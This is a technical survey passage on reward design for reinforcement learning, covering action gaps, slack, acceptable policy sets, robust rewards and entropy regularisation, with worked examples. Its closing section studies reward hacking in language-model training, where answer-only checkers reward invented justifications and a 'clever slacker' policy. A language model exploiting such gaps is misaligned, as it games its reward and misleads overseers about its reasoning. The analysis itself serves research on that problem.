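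The margin may be smaller between grid points than at them. If every state is within a distance h of a grid point, and the margin of a reward of size 1 changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the permitted estimation error falls from β/2 to (β − hρ)/2. A finer grid reduces h and so allows larger errors in the data. Under further conditions on the transition probabilities, Dexter and colleagues prove that the reward is strictly inducing in every state, with a sample size of order K² log K/(β − hρ)². The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the problem splits into parts that evolve independently.

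### What the experiments measured

In the comparison with Ng and Russell's program described earlier, Komanduru and Honorio used problems with γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032. Their own program, with a margin of 1, reached 100% success soon after the number of samples passed the amount sufficient under the theorem.

The test for success was F(s, a) · R̂ ≥ 0, which is weak optimality. A reward with a tie in the true environment would have passed, and so would the all-zero reward. So in each case where Ng and Russell's program failed, another action was strictly better than the expert's.

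Ties under the estimated probabilities could still have caused those failures. When two actions tie under the estimates, one is almost always slightly better in the true environment. More data makes the difference smaller but does not make the expert's action more likely to be the better one. A solution with three such ties, each equally likely to break either way, would pass the test one time in eight, however many samples the designer collected. A margin removes this problem because the expert's lead stays fixed while the estimation errors shrink.

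The published version adds three other methods, which also performed far worse. One is Bayesian IRL, which computes how probable different rewards are given the expert's behaviour. But some of these methods are designed to match the expert's value or to allow for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, so the test measures something they were not built to do. In the 2021 paper, all five methods, including the one with a margin, succeeded less than half the time on seven-state problems when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound.

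These problems need many samples because β is small. With five states and actions, n²/β² · log(nk) is about 8 million, and the full formula gives about 700 million samples for 95% confidence, even with α at its maximum of 1/5. The low discount factor reduces the number needed, since a reward two steps away counts for only 1% of its value. With γ = 0.9 and the same β, the formula would give about 70,000 times as many samples. The experiments therefore support the theory for short-sighted agents in small environments but provide little evidence about tasks in which actions are rewarded much later.

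### Learners that fall short of the maximum

Slack also matters when the rewards and the environment are exactly right but the agent has not finished learning. Let σ be the agent's current policy and π the expert's. The formula for one-step deviations from the earlier section extends to any policy:

V^π(start) − V^σ(start) = Σ N(s) · (Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, σ(s))),

where the sum runs over all states and N(s) is the discounted number of visits that σ makes to s. States in which the two policies agree contribute nothing. Every other visit costs at least the smallest action gap g, so

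discounted number of departures ≤ (shortfall in value)/g.

An agent that starts in s3 with rewards of (1, 0, −1) and comes within 0.01 of the best possible value therefore goes to C at most 1% of the time. If the gap in s3 were only 0.01, the agent could go to C every time and still come within 0.01 of the best value. With a tie, it could go to C any fraction of the time and still achieve the best value exactly.

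Rakhsha and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that learns while it acts. They measure its performance by its regret, the total reward it has missed so far compared with an agent that followed the optimal policy from the start. If the target policy's long-run average reward beats that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε, then

expected number of departures ≤ (μ/ε) · (expected regret + 2V).

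Here μ is the largest share of time that any one-step deviation spends in the state where it deviates, and V is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, measured relative to the average reward. The factor μ/ε appears because the margin in average reward equals the action gap times the share of time spent in the state, so the action gap for each deviation is at least ε/μ.

Suppose μ is 0.5, V is 10 and the agent's expected regret after a million steps is 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the agent departs from the target policy at most 5,100 times on average, or in about 0.5% of steps. With ε = 0.01, the limit is ten times as high.

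Many algorithms are proven to have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. With such an algorithm, the share of steps in which the agent departs from the target shrinks towards zero for any positive slack ε. The size of ε determines how long this takes. The result does not help when nobody can bound the learner's regret.

### What slack costs

If the designer starts from an existing reward function, more slack generally means a larger change to it. Rakhsha and colleagues give limits on the change in both directions. The upper limit comes from the method described earlier, which only penalises actions outside the target policy. Let χ_max be the largest penalty that this method requires. The smallest possible value for the largest single change in the reward then satisfies

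(ω/2) · χ_max ≤ largest change ≤ χ_max.

ω measures how much the actions' consequences overlap. It is 1 if every action in every state leads to the same distribution of next states, and 0 if there is a pair of actions, in the same state or in different ones, with no next state in common. When ω is 0, the lower limit is also 0 and so uninformative.

If the target policy already beats every deviation by ε, the slack requires no penalties. For larger ε, the penalties rise steadily, and fastest in states the agent rarely visits.

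Rakhsha and colleagues test this in a four-state environment in which the agent's next state is random 10% of the time, so ω is 0.1 and the lower limit is a twentieth of the upper one. The required change grew as they raised ε from 0 to 1. It could be much smaller when they also changed the rewards for the target's own actions instead of only penalising the alternatives.

Too much slack can also lead an observer who infers a reward to exclude the true one. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, the expert's true rewards are 1 for a muffin and 0.99 for a cake. An observer who keeps rewards between −1 and 1 and requires a lead of 0.1 will reject these rewards, even though the expert always eats the muffin.

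### Robust reward design

The bounds so far start from a given target policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who cares about the result and must also choose the policy. In the paper's main application, a network's defender places decoys to lure an attacker away from the real targets. The defender has a limited budget and can add rewards only in certain states. The attacker then maximises the combined reward.

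In one of their examples, the budget forces a tie. An agent in a small grid can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the designer can add up to 1 unit of reward to a cell on the way to the second goal. Spending the full budget makes both routes worth 3. The designer receives 1 if the agent passes through that cell and 0 otherwise, so the result depends on how the agent breaks the tie. With a budget of 1.1, the designer could make the desired route strictly better.

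Wu and colleagues look for rewards with a safety margin. An allocation has margin c if the same behaviour remains optimal after any changes to the added rewards whose absolute values sum to at most c. They prove that an allocation with a positive margin gives the designer the full payoff however the agent breaks ties. The designer also gets this payoff if the agent misperceives the added rewards, as long as the errors sum to less than c. An allocation with a positive margin exists exactly when the designer could get the best payoff without spending the whole budget, assuming ties are broken in the designer's favour.

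This margin limits the sum of the errors, while the bound at the start of this section limits the error in each state. The two limits can differ considerably. In the six-state example, the rewards (1, 0, −1) withstand errors of up to 0.5 in every state at once, or a total error of up to 1, even if all of it falls on a single state.

Wu and colleagues compared the allocation with the largest margin to one from a standard method that assumes the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The table shows the defender's payoff when the attacker picks the option worst for the defender among those within a tiny tolerance of the attacker's optimum.

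| Environment | Payoff with favourable ties | Standard method, unfavourable ties | Largest margin, unfavourable ties | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-by-6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.087 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.061 |
| Network attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.333 |

In the attack graph, the standard method could lose more than half of the expected payoff, while in the larger grid there was almost nothing to gain over it. A designer cannot tell which case applies without checking. Finding the largest margin requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is harder than solving a linear program because some variables must be whole numbers. For the smaller grid, this took 10 to 20 rounds of up to six minutes each on a laptop.

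Wu and colleagues also consider an attacker who does not always choose the best option. The bound on the loss of payoff is then inversely proportional to b, the gap in the attacker's total reward between the best deterministic policies and the next best. An allocation that only just makes the desired behaviour optimal has a small b, so it offers little protection against such an attacker.

### One reward for several environments

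The theorem on estimated probabilities also applies when the environment changes after the designer has chosen the reward, with the original environment's probabilities as the estimates and the new environment's as the true ones. If the reward R has a margin of ε in the original environment and no entry of F changes by more than η, its margin in the new environment is at least ε − η‖R‖₁.

Suppose half of all moves from s1 and s2 to A now end in C. The entries of F for these choices change from (2, −2, 0) to (1, −2, 1), so η is 1. The rewards (0.5, 0, −0.5) have a margin of 1 and a size of 1, so the guaranteed margin falls to 0. Moving to A does tie with moving to B, because an equal chance of 0.5 and −0.5 is worth the same as B's reward of 0.

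A designer who knows both environments in advance can do better by putting the constraints of both into one linear program. With rewards between −1 and 1, the solution that maximizes the smallest action gap is (1, −0.5, −1). It makes the expert policy the only optimal one in both environments, with a gap of at least 0.5. Designing for the original environment alone would allow a gap of 1, so covering the second environment halves the slack.

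Abel and colleagues prove that this approach works for any finite list of environments with the same states and actions. An efficient algorithm finds a single reward that conveys the task in all of them, if one exists. They also prove that such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. They interpret this to mean that Alice, the designer, must know precisely which environment Bob, the agent, will inhabit.

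With rewards on states, a small change to the example produces such a conflict. Suppose the expert presses the left button in s1, which leads to A in one environment and to B in another, while the right button does the opposite. The first environment requires A's reward to be higher than B's, and the second requires the reverse. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but they contradict each other, so no single triple of rewards meets both and more slack cannot help.

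For a single deterministic policy, a designer can avoid the conflict by letting the reward depend on the action. The action-copying reward has a gap of 1 in every environment with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues allow such rewards, so their negative result must come from tasks that involve several policies or a ranking of behaviours. Their warning to Alice is too strong for a designer who only wants one fixed policy. But a fixed policy is often not what the designer wants once the environment has changed, as in the earlier example of rewired controls.

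The requirement is harder to meet for inferred rewards, because the observer usually wants the agent to do what the expert would do in a new environment. Strict optimality in the original environment does not guarantee this. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are (1, 0, −10) and the inferred rewards are (1, 0, −1), both of which strictly induce the expert policy. Suppose a new state is then added in which one action leads to A with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, while the other leads to B. The gamble is worth 0.2 under the inferred rewards and −3.4 under the true ones, while B is worth 0 under both, so the agent takes a gamble that the expert would refuse.

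Observing the expert in more environments narrows the range of possible rewards. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, an expert who refuses this gamble shows that C is worth less than −1.5, which rules out the inferred rewards. The refusal does not show whether C is worth −2 or −1,000, so the agent could still choose wrongly when a gamble has a smaller chance of C. The 2022 result about two experts generalizes this problem.

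## Accepting a set of policies instead of one

Requiring the expert policy to be the only optimal one may be stricter than the task needs. Often several policies are acceptable, and the agent only has to avoid the bad ones. Suppose B and C in the six-state example are equally harmless, so the designer does not mind where the agent goes from s3. A reward that makes B better than C then rules out an acceptable policy.

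An acceptable set is a set of policies any of which the designer would be content to see. For such a set, the strict condition requires every policy outside it to be worse than every policy inside it. Abel and colleagues study sets of deterministic policies and distinguish two versions of this condition, which both compare policies by their value from the start. In the equal version, all acceptable policies are optimal and no other policy is. In the range version, acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. A reward that meets the equal version also meets the range version.

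A designer who only wants to rule out bad behaviour needs a weaker condition than either version, which we can call containment. Containment requires every optimal policy to be acceptable, but it allows some acceptable policies to rank below some unacceptable ones.

To compare the conditions, suppose the agent in the six-state example starts in each choice state with equal probability. The acceptable policies go to A from s1 and s2, and to either B or C from s3. The table shows the sum of each policy's values from the three choice states.

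| rA, rB, rC | Acceptable, B from s3 | Acceptable, C from s3 | Best unacceptable policy | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | equal, range, containment |
| 3, 1, 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | range, containment |
| 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | containment |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | none |

The rewards (1, 0, 0) are only weakly consistent with the expert policy, but their optimal policies are exactly the acceptable ones. With (2, 1, 0), going to C from s3 loses as much reward as going to B from s1. An agent that settles for a nearly optimal policy could therefore do either, though a perfect maximiser would do neither.

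### Computing a reward for an acceptable set

Abel and colleagues use a linear program to find a reward for the equal version. The value of a policy π from the start is ρ(π) · R, where ρ(π) is the policy's occupancy measure, its list of discounted visit counts.

The program does not compare the acceptable policies with every other policy. It uses only the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. Let g₀ be any one of the acceptable policies. The program is

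maximise ε

subject to ρ(g) · R = ρ(g₀) · R for every acceptable policy g,

and ρ(f) · R + ε ≤ ρ(g₀) · R for every fringe policy f.

If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm returns the reward; otherwise, it reports that no suitable reward exists. As in the programs for a single policy, ε replaces a strict inequality. For the range version, the designer drops the equalities and requires every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by ε.

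Considering only fringe policies is enough because any policy that is not optimal in every state can be improved by changing its action in one state, and such a change never lowers its value from the start. If we start from an acceptable policy and keep improving it this way, we never leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy, which is worse. We therefore end with an acceptable policy that is optimal in every state. Any other policy that is optimal in every state is also acceptable, because we can reach it by switching between tied actions one state at a time without losing value.

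An unacceptable policy can be improved in the same way. The path ends inside the acceptable set, so it must first pass through a policy in the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as good as the original policy, and every acceptable policy is better than the fringe policy, so every acceptable policy is also better than the original.

Abel and colleagues place no limit on the rewards, either in the program or in their appendix proof. If a suitable reward exists, ε therefore has no maximum, as with a single policy, so an implementation needs a limit such as −1 ≤ R ≤ 1. The choice of limit changes the size of ε but not whether it is positive.

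With this limit and rewards only in A, B and C, the program can be solved by hand for the acceptable set in the table. The equality constraint requires rB = rC, and rewards of (1, −1, −1) give A the largest lead. Ng and Russell's program returned the same rewards for the expert policy alone. The tie in s3 was a defect in that case, but here the designer asked for it. If C's true reward is −10, the mistake is calling both policies acceptable.

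The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of acceptable policies, but that number can be enormous. A designer who allows two actions in each of 20 states accepts more than a million policies.

The method also relies on rewards that can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that a related problem is NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1. The problem is to decide whether any such reward function can meet a list of requirements that one policy must beat another. The proof encodes logic puzzles by turning each true-or-false variable into two final states, one for the variable and one for its negation. The requirements ensure that exactly one of the two has a reward of 1. For a clause such as "x or y or z", an action leads to one of the three matching states, each with equal probability, and must beat an action with a reward of 0. It does so only if at least one of x, y and z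 is true. Since the result concerns rankings of policies, it does not show that the problem is equally hard for acceptable sets.

### Sets that no reward can express

Some acceptable sets have no suitable reward, even if the reward can depend on the action. The standard example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Each policy is named by its action in the left state followed by its action in the right state, so 12 takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. The designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state, so 12 and 21 are acceptable, while 11 and 22 are not. This matches the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

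Suppose that the agent starts in the left state and moves to the other state at every step, whatever it does. A policy's value is then the sum of what it earns in the left state and what it earns in the right state, so

V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21).

If 12 and 21 are both optimal with value v, the right-hand side is 2v. Neither 11 nor 22 can be worth more than v, so both must be worth exactly v, and all four policies are optimal. The range version fails too, because if 12 and 21 were each worth more than either 11 or 22, the right-hand side would be larger than the left.

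Abel and colleagues explain that a reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another, and that changing the transition probabilities or discount factor would not help. Their proof about the fringe implies that if a reward meets either version of the condition, we can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time without leaving the set. But the policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, and the only policies between them, 11 and 22, are not acceptable. The same test rules out a task in which a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks, because the four acceptable policies differ in every cell.

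The range version does help if the designer also accepts 11, leaving only 22 unacceptable. The equal version still fails, because if 11, 12 and 21 are all worth v, the equation makes 22 worth v as well. But suppose that action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 0 in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are

V(11) = 10, V(12) = 5.26, V(21) = 4.74 and V(22) = 0.

Every acceptable policy beats policy 22 by at least 4.74. But policy 11 is the only optimal one, so this reward does not leave the agent free to choose among the acceptable policies. The range version orders the policies correctly, which matters for an agent that falls well short of the maximum.

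In the XOR case, a designer who needs only containment can simply reward action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. This makes 12 the only optimal policy, and 12 is acceptable. In general, a reward that strictly induces any one member of an acceptable set achieves containment. The designer gives up the other acceptable policies, which is a loss if one of them would have been easier to learn.

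A reward that depends on past actions would also work. If the agent earns 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one, policies 12 and 21 both have value 9 and the other two have value 0. Abel and colleagues leave such rewards out of their study, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length.

### How often a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by running their algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many settings. The basic environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They then varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed.

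In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The range version succeeded more often than the equal version. Most clearly, success became rarer as the acceptable policies differed in more states, as one would expect if the set must be connected by one-state changes. Success also became rarer as the sets grew. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Designers also do not pick acceptable policies at random, so the results give little indication of how often a real task would fail.

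A separate experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed this way. It used a textbook four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to its chosen direction. Both acceptable policies are very cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error, for 250 episodes of 10 steps each. Over 50 runs, it quickly learned an acceptable policy from the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies on average.

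This does not make the usual reward worse, because that reward favours different policies and the experiment measured only how closely the agent matched the two policies the designer had listed. The designed reward also contained much more information, since the designer had to know the acceptable policies before computing it.

### Rewards with several components

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the agent several rewards, each with its own minimum. A policy is acceptable if its value from the start reaches the minimum for every reward. In the XOR example, with a discount factor of 0.9, action 1 gives rewards of (0, 0) and action 2 gives (1, −1), and the two minimums are 2 and −8. The value for the first reward is the discounted number of times the agent takes action 2, and the value for the second is the negative of that number. The minimums therefore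 require the number to be between 2 and 8. If the agent alternates between the states as before, the number is 0 for policy 11, 4.74 for 12, 5.26 for 21 and 10 for 22. Only 12 and 21 are acceptable, and the minimums separate them from the other two policies by a wide margin.

Miura treats each policy's visit counts as a point in space. A single reward with a minimum can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups do not overlap. In the XOR case they overlap, because the point halfway between 12 and 21 is also halfway between 11 and 22. With several rewards, it is enough that no unacceptable policy lies in the hull of the acceptable ones. This holds for deterministic policies, since each is a corner of the shape formed by all policies, unless an acceptable policy has exactly the same visit counts as an unacceptable one, as happens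 when they differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

The approach never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards. It also requires an agent that meets several minimums instead of maximising one total. And it cannot exclude every randomised policy. In the XOR example, an agent that tosses a fair coin in each state has visit counts exactly halfway between those of policies 12 and 21, so it meets any set of minimums that they both meet, even though it repeats its previous action half the time.

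### Staying within the original optimal policies

When a teacher replaces a reward that is too sparse for fast learning, the acceptable policies are those that are optimal under the original reward. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must belong to this set. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that looks for rewards that meet this requirement and give the agent useful feedback early, but are zero in most states so that people can understand them.

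Devidze sets out the constraints in detail. Let π be a policy that is optimal under the original reward, and let Δ(s) be the smallest amount by which the best action in state s beats a suboptimal one under that reward. The new reward must satisfy

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) + Δ(s)

for every action a that was originally suboptimal. For actions that were originally optimal, the margin is zero. The policy π therefore stays optimal, and any other policy that is optimal under the new reward uses only actions that were optimal before.

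The margin keeps bad actions behind good ones but allows ties among the good ones. Suppose the original rewards in the six-state example are (1, 0, 0) and π is the expert policy. The new rewards must keep A at least 1 ahead of B and not put C ahead of B. Both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1) qualify. The original reward always satisfies the constraints because the margins come from it, so a solution always exists.

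A fixed margin would not guarantee this. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) use a version of the constraints in which each action must be worse than the target policy's action by at least as much as it was under the original reward. They note that replacing these original gaps with a fixed ε would still make the target policy optimal but could exclude the original reward. In the example, (1, 0, 0) would fail because B is not better than C. They add that, with a fixed ε, a policy that is optimal under the new reward might not have been optimal under the original one. This does not follow if the target policy was originally optimal and the margin applies to every other action, because the target is then the only optimal policy.

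Devidze tested the method on a 49-cell grid divided into four rooms, where the original reward was 10 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. One alternative was a hand-crafted reward that, in five intermediate cells, paid 1 for a correct action and −1 for any other. Another was potential-based shaping, which gives each cell a score and adds the discounted change in score to the reward at every step. The table shows how long the agent took to reach 95% of the best expected reward.

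| Reward | Cells with a non-zero reward | Smallest lead over an originally suboptimal action | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.0009 | 20,570 |
| Hand-crafted | 6 | −0.1645 | never reached |
| Devidze's method, 5 extra cells | 6 | 0.0009 | 822 |
| Devidze's method, all cells | 49 | 1.5147 | 90 |
| Potential-based shaping | 49 | 0.0009 | 15 |

The hand-crafted reward made a bad policy optimal, and the agent got stuck with it. The constraints prevented this with the same number of cells. But a lead of 0.0009 offers almost no protection against errors. With a discount factor of 0.95, the general bound from the previous section covers only reward errors below about 0.00002. A margin copied from the original task can be no larger than that task's gaps, so a designer who expects errors has to require a larger margin.

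### Keeping the agent away from inadmissible actions

Banihashem and colleagues define a set of acceptable policies by the actions those policies avoid. The designer marks certain actions as inadmissible, such as stepping to the edge of a cliff. A policy is admissible if it takes none of these actions in the states it visits. The designer must choose a reward for which every deterministic policy with a discounted score less than ε below the maximum is admissible, because the agent may pick any of these policies.

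Here the agent may be imperfect, so the designer sets the margin ε according to how far the agent's policy may score below the best one. Every inadmissible policy must score at least ε below the best policy, while admissible policies may have any score. Even if the original optimal policy is admissible, the designer may have to change the reward to create this gap.

The designer also wants to change the existing reward as little as possible and to keep the agent's performance under that reward high. Banihashem and colleagues measure the change by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a number λ sets the weight of performance relative to it. They prove that, with S states and A actions, it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution whose combined objective is within a factor of √((S · A)^(1−p)) of the lowest possible, for any p between 0 and 1. This holds for any fixed positive ε,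 even when λ = 0. The problem is hard because the designer accepts many policies, and a short list of forbidden actions can leave exponentially many admissible policies.

Their practical method therefore returns to a single policy. It chooses one admissible policy and changes the reward so that every policy within ε of the maximum agrees with it in the states it visits. The best choice of policy is still hard to find, but any solution of this kind also solves the original problem. In the worst case, the best solution of this kind exceeds the true optimum by

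(ε/μ) · √(S · A),

where μ is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state. This guarantee can be weak. With 25 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, it allows an excess of 100.

If actions do not affect which state comes next, the problem has an exact and simple solution. In each state, the designer raises the reward of the best admissible action and lowers any other rewards that are too high, until the admissible action leads by ε divided by the share of time spent in that state. Suppose that walking on the grass has a reward of 10, taking the path has a reward of 4, and only the path is admissible. With ε = 1 and half of the agent's time spent in this state, the path must lead by 2. The smallest change lowers the reward for the grass to 6 and raises the reward for the path to 8, and its size is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Lowering only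 the reward for the grass would require a change of size 8.

For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues start with the admissible policy that performs best under the original reward, then search for a better compromise by forbidding one of its actions at a time. They compare this local search with two simpler methods. One always induces the best-performing admissible policy. The other picks an admissible policy that minimizes the largest loss in action value across the states it visits. The table shows the cost of changing the reward minus the agent's performance, so lower numbers are better, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

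| Environment | Best-performing admissible policy | Smallest loss in action value | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action that an attacker could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the local search kept the best-performing admissible policy, which takes a longer path to the goal to avoid the edge. The second environment has three goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the most valuable one is inadmissible. The local search sent the agent to the goal worth 5 because making the agent prefer the goal worth 10 would have required a larger change to the reward. A designer who cares more about performance can raise λ.

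## Entropy regularisation and tied rewards in language-model training

So far the agent has maximised only its reward, so it could choose any of the actions that tied for best. Many learning algorithms also add a bonus for acting randomly, a method called entropy regularisation. Every reward function then has exactly one optimal policy. This policy gives tied actions equal probability, which makes it predictable, but it is still not the expert policy.

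Language-model training uses a term closely related to this bonus, and its rewards contain many ties. For example, a checker that grades only the final answer gives the same reward for every way of reaching it.

### One optimal policy for every reward

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

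It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log 2, or about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two. An agent with an entropy bonus maximises the expected discounted total of

reward + τ · H(π(· | s)),

where the temperature τ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This requires Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s) to be the same for every action in the state, which gives

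π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b. There is no second optimum, because entropy is strictly concave: a mixture of two different policies in a state always has more entropy than the average of the two. Cao and colleagues point out that every action keeps a positive probability, that a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and that the agent approaches an ordinary maximiser as τ approaches 0. If only the total from the start counts, the policy is unique only in the states the agent can reach, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note.

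The action values in this formula include future bonuses, so the agent favours actions that lead to states with more good choices. Suppose two actions lead to equally good futures, but the first leads to a state with two equally good actions and the second to a state with only one. With τ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, the first action is worth an extra 0.5 · 0.5 · log 2, or about 0.17, and the agent takes it 59% of the time.

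Observers who infer rewards from people's behaviour have a further reason to assume an entropy bonus. People make mistakes, and a model of a perfect maximiser assigns zero probability to any demonstration that contains one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the bonus lets the observer treat these mistakes as random errors.

### Why the action gap still matters

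With only two actions, the formula depends on the action gap alone. The expert's action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/τ)).

| Action gap | Probability of the expert's action, τ = 0.5 | Probability of the expert's action, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.88 | above 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |

In the six-state example, the absorbing states offer no choice, so they add no future entropy bonus and the action values stay the same. With τ = 0.5, the rewards (1, 0, −1) send the agent to the expert's destination 88% of the time from every choice state. The tied rewards (1, −1, −1) raise this to 98% in s1 and s2, but in s3 they send the agent to C half the time. If C's true reward is −10, the average loss from s3 is 5 under the tied rewards and 1.2 under (1, 0, −1).

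Each of these rewards has a unique optimal policy, but neither strictly induces the expert policy. No reward can, because a deterministic policy gives some actions zero probability. But a randomised policy can now be the only optimal one. A designer who wants the patrol robot to choose A over B 70% of the time can set a gap of 0.5 · log(0.7/0.3), or 0.42.

Slack therefore has a new job. Suppose the expert's action beats each of k alternatives by at least g. The agent then takes it with probability at least p if

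g ≥ τ · log(k · p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.99 and τ = 0.5, the required reward gap is 2.3 with one alternative and up to 7.7 with 50,000, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model. With entropy regularisation, the scale of the rewards also matters, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

### The rewards behind a given policy

Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy, the environment, the discount factor and τ. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards which produce this policy are exactly those of the form

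R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v assigns any number to each state. The result requires every action to have a positive probability, since the logarithm of zero is not a number. The chosen v turns out to be the agent's optimal value, bonuses included.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives a reward of τ log π(a | s) for each action. For probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 with τ = 0.5, the rewards are −0.06 and −1.06, which differ by the required 1. Other choices of v shift reward between earlier and later steps. In the six-state example, raising v(A) by 5 lowers the reward for entering A by 2.5 and raises the reward for each step in A by 2.5. Discounted to the moment of entry, the later increases total exactly 2.5 and cancel the reduction, so the agent's choices do not change.

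With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The other n remain free, so many rewards share the same optimal policy, although each reward has only one. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward is enough to determine it up to a constant, provided their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. Shehab and colleagues study tasks of fixed length in which the reward may change at every step, so even more rewards fit the same policy. Among these, they prefer rewards that change as rarely as possible.

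An observer learns more from these probabilities than from a perfect maximiser's choices, because they show the size of each reward gap as well as its sign. With τ = 0.5, the expert whose true rewards were 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for soup would eat the muffin 50% of the time, the cake 49% and the soup 1%. The observer could tell that cake is a good substitute for the muffin and soup is not.

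### Xu's theorems on the policy cliff

In the earlier example, changing C's inferred reward by 0.02 raised the loss from 0 to 10. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that such jumps occur at every tie when the reward may depend on the action.

Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie in some state and the agent takes a₁. Raise the action value of a₂ by a small amount ε and leave the others alone. The Bellman equation then gives the reward that produces these new values:

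R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b),

where the maximum is over the actions b in the next state. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but a₂ is now the only optimal action in that state. As ε shrinks to zero, the reward returns to the original and the policy does not. An agent that splits its choices evenly between m tied actions also jumps, and the share of probability that moves is (m − 1)/m. With ten tied actions, that is 90%.

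Xu also proves that the policy changes continuously wherever the optimal action is unique for all nearby rewards. In a finite environment, any strictly inducing reward meets this condition. The best achievable total reward always changes continuously, even where the policy does not, so a switch between nearly tied actions matters only if they differ in some way the reward leaves out.

An entropy bonus removes the jump. If no reward changes by more than δ, Xu shows that the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

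δ/(2τ(1 − γ)).

A function with such a bound is Lipschitz continuous. The proof combines the earlier limit on changes in action values with the fact that changing them by x moves at most x/(2τ) of the probability. In the six-state example with τ = 0.5, a change of 0.02 can move at most 4% of the probability. In s3, 1% actually moves, compared with 100% without the entropy bonus.

Entropy regularisation lowers the agent's reward by at most the entropy bonus it collects, which cannot exceed τ log k/(1 − γ) with k actions. Halving the temperature τ halves this limit but doubles the policy's possible sensitivity to the reward. A low temperature with a long horizon therefore offers little protection. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a complete change of behaviour once δ reaches 0.0002.

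### Ties between routes to the same answer

Xu applies these results to a language model by treating the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Any response that ends in the correct answer gets 1, whether it reasons soundly or invents a justification for a lucky guess, and whether it is short or rambling.

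Xu describes the result as a "clever slacker". The true reward is the training reward plus a missing part, such as following the requested format. Suppose the model's policy is optimal for the training reward, but the model reaches a point where some action that is also optimal for that reward would earn more of the missing part than the policy does. The policy is then suboptimal for the true reward.

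Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make a chosen action strictly better than one it tied with. A bonus for a structured format can therefore switch the model to that format, and a penalty on length favours the shortest of several correct solutions.

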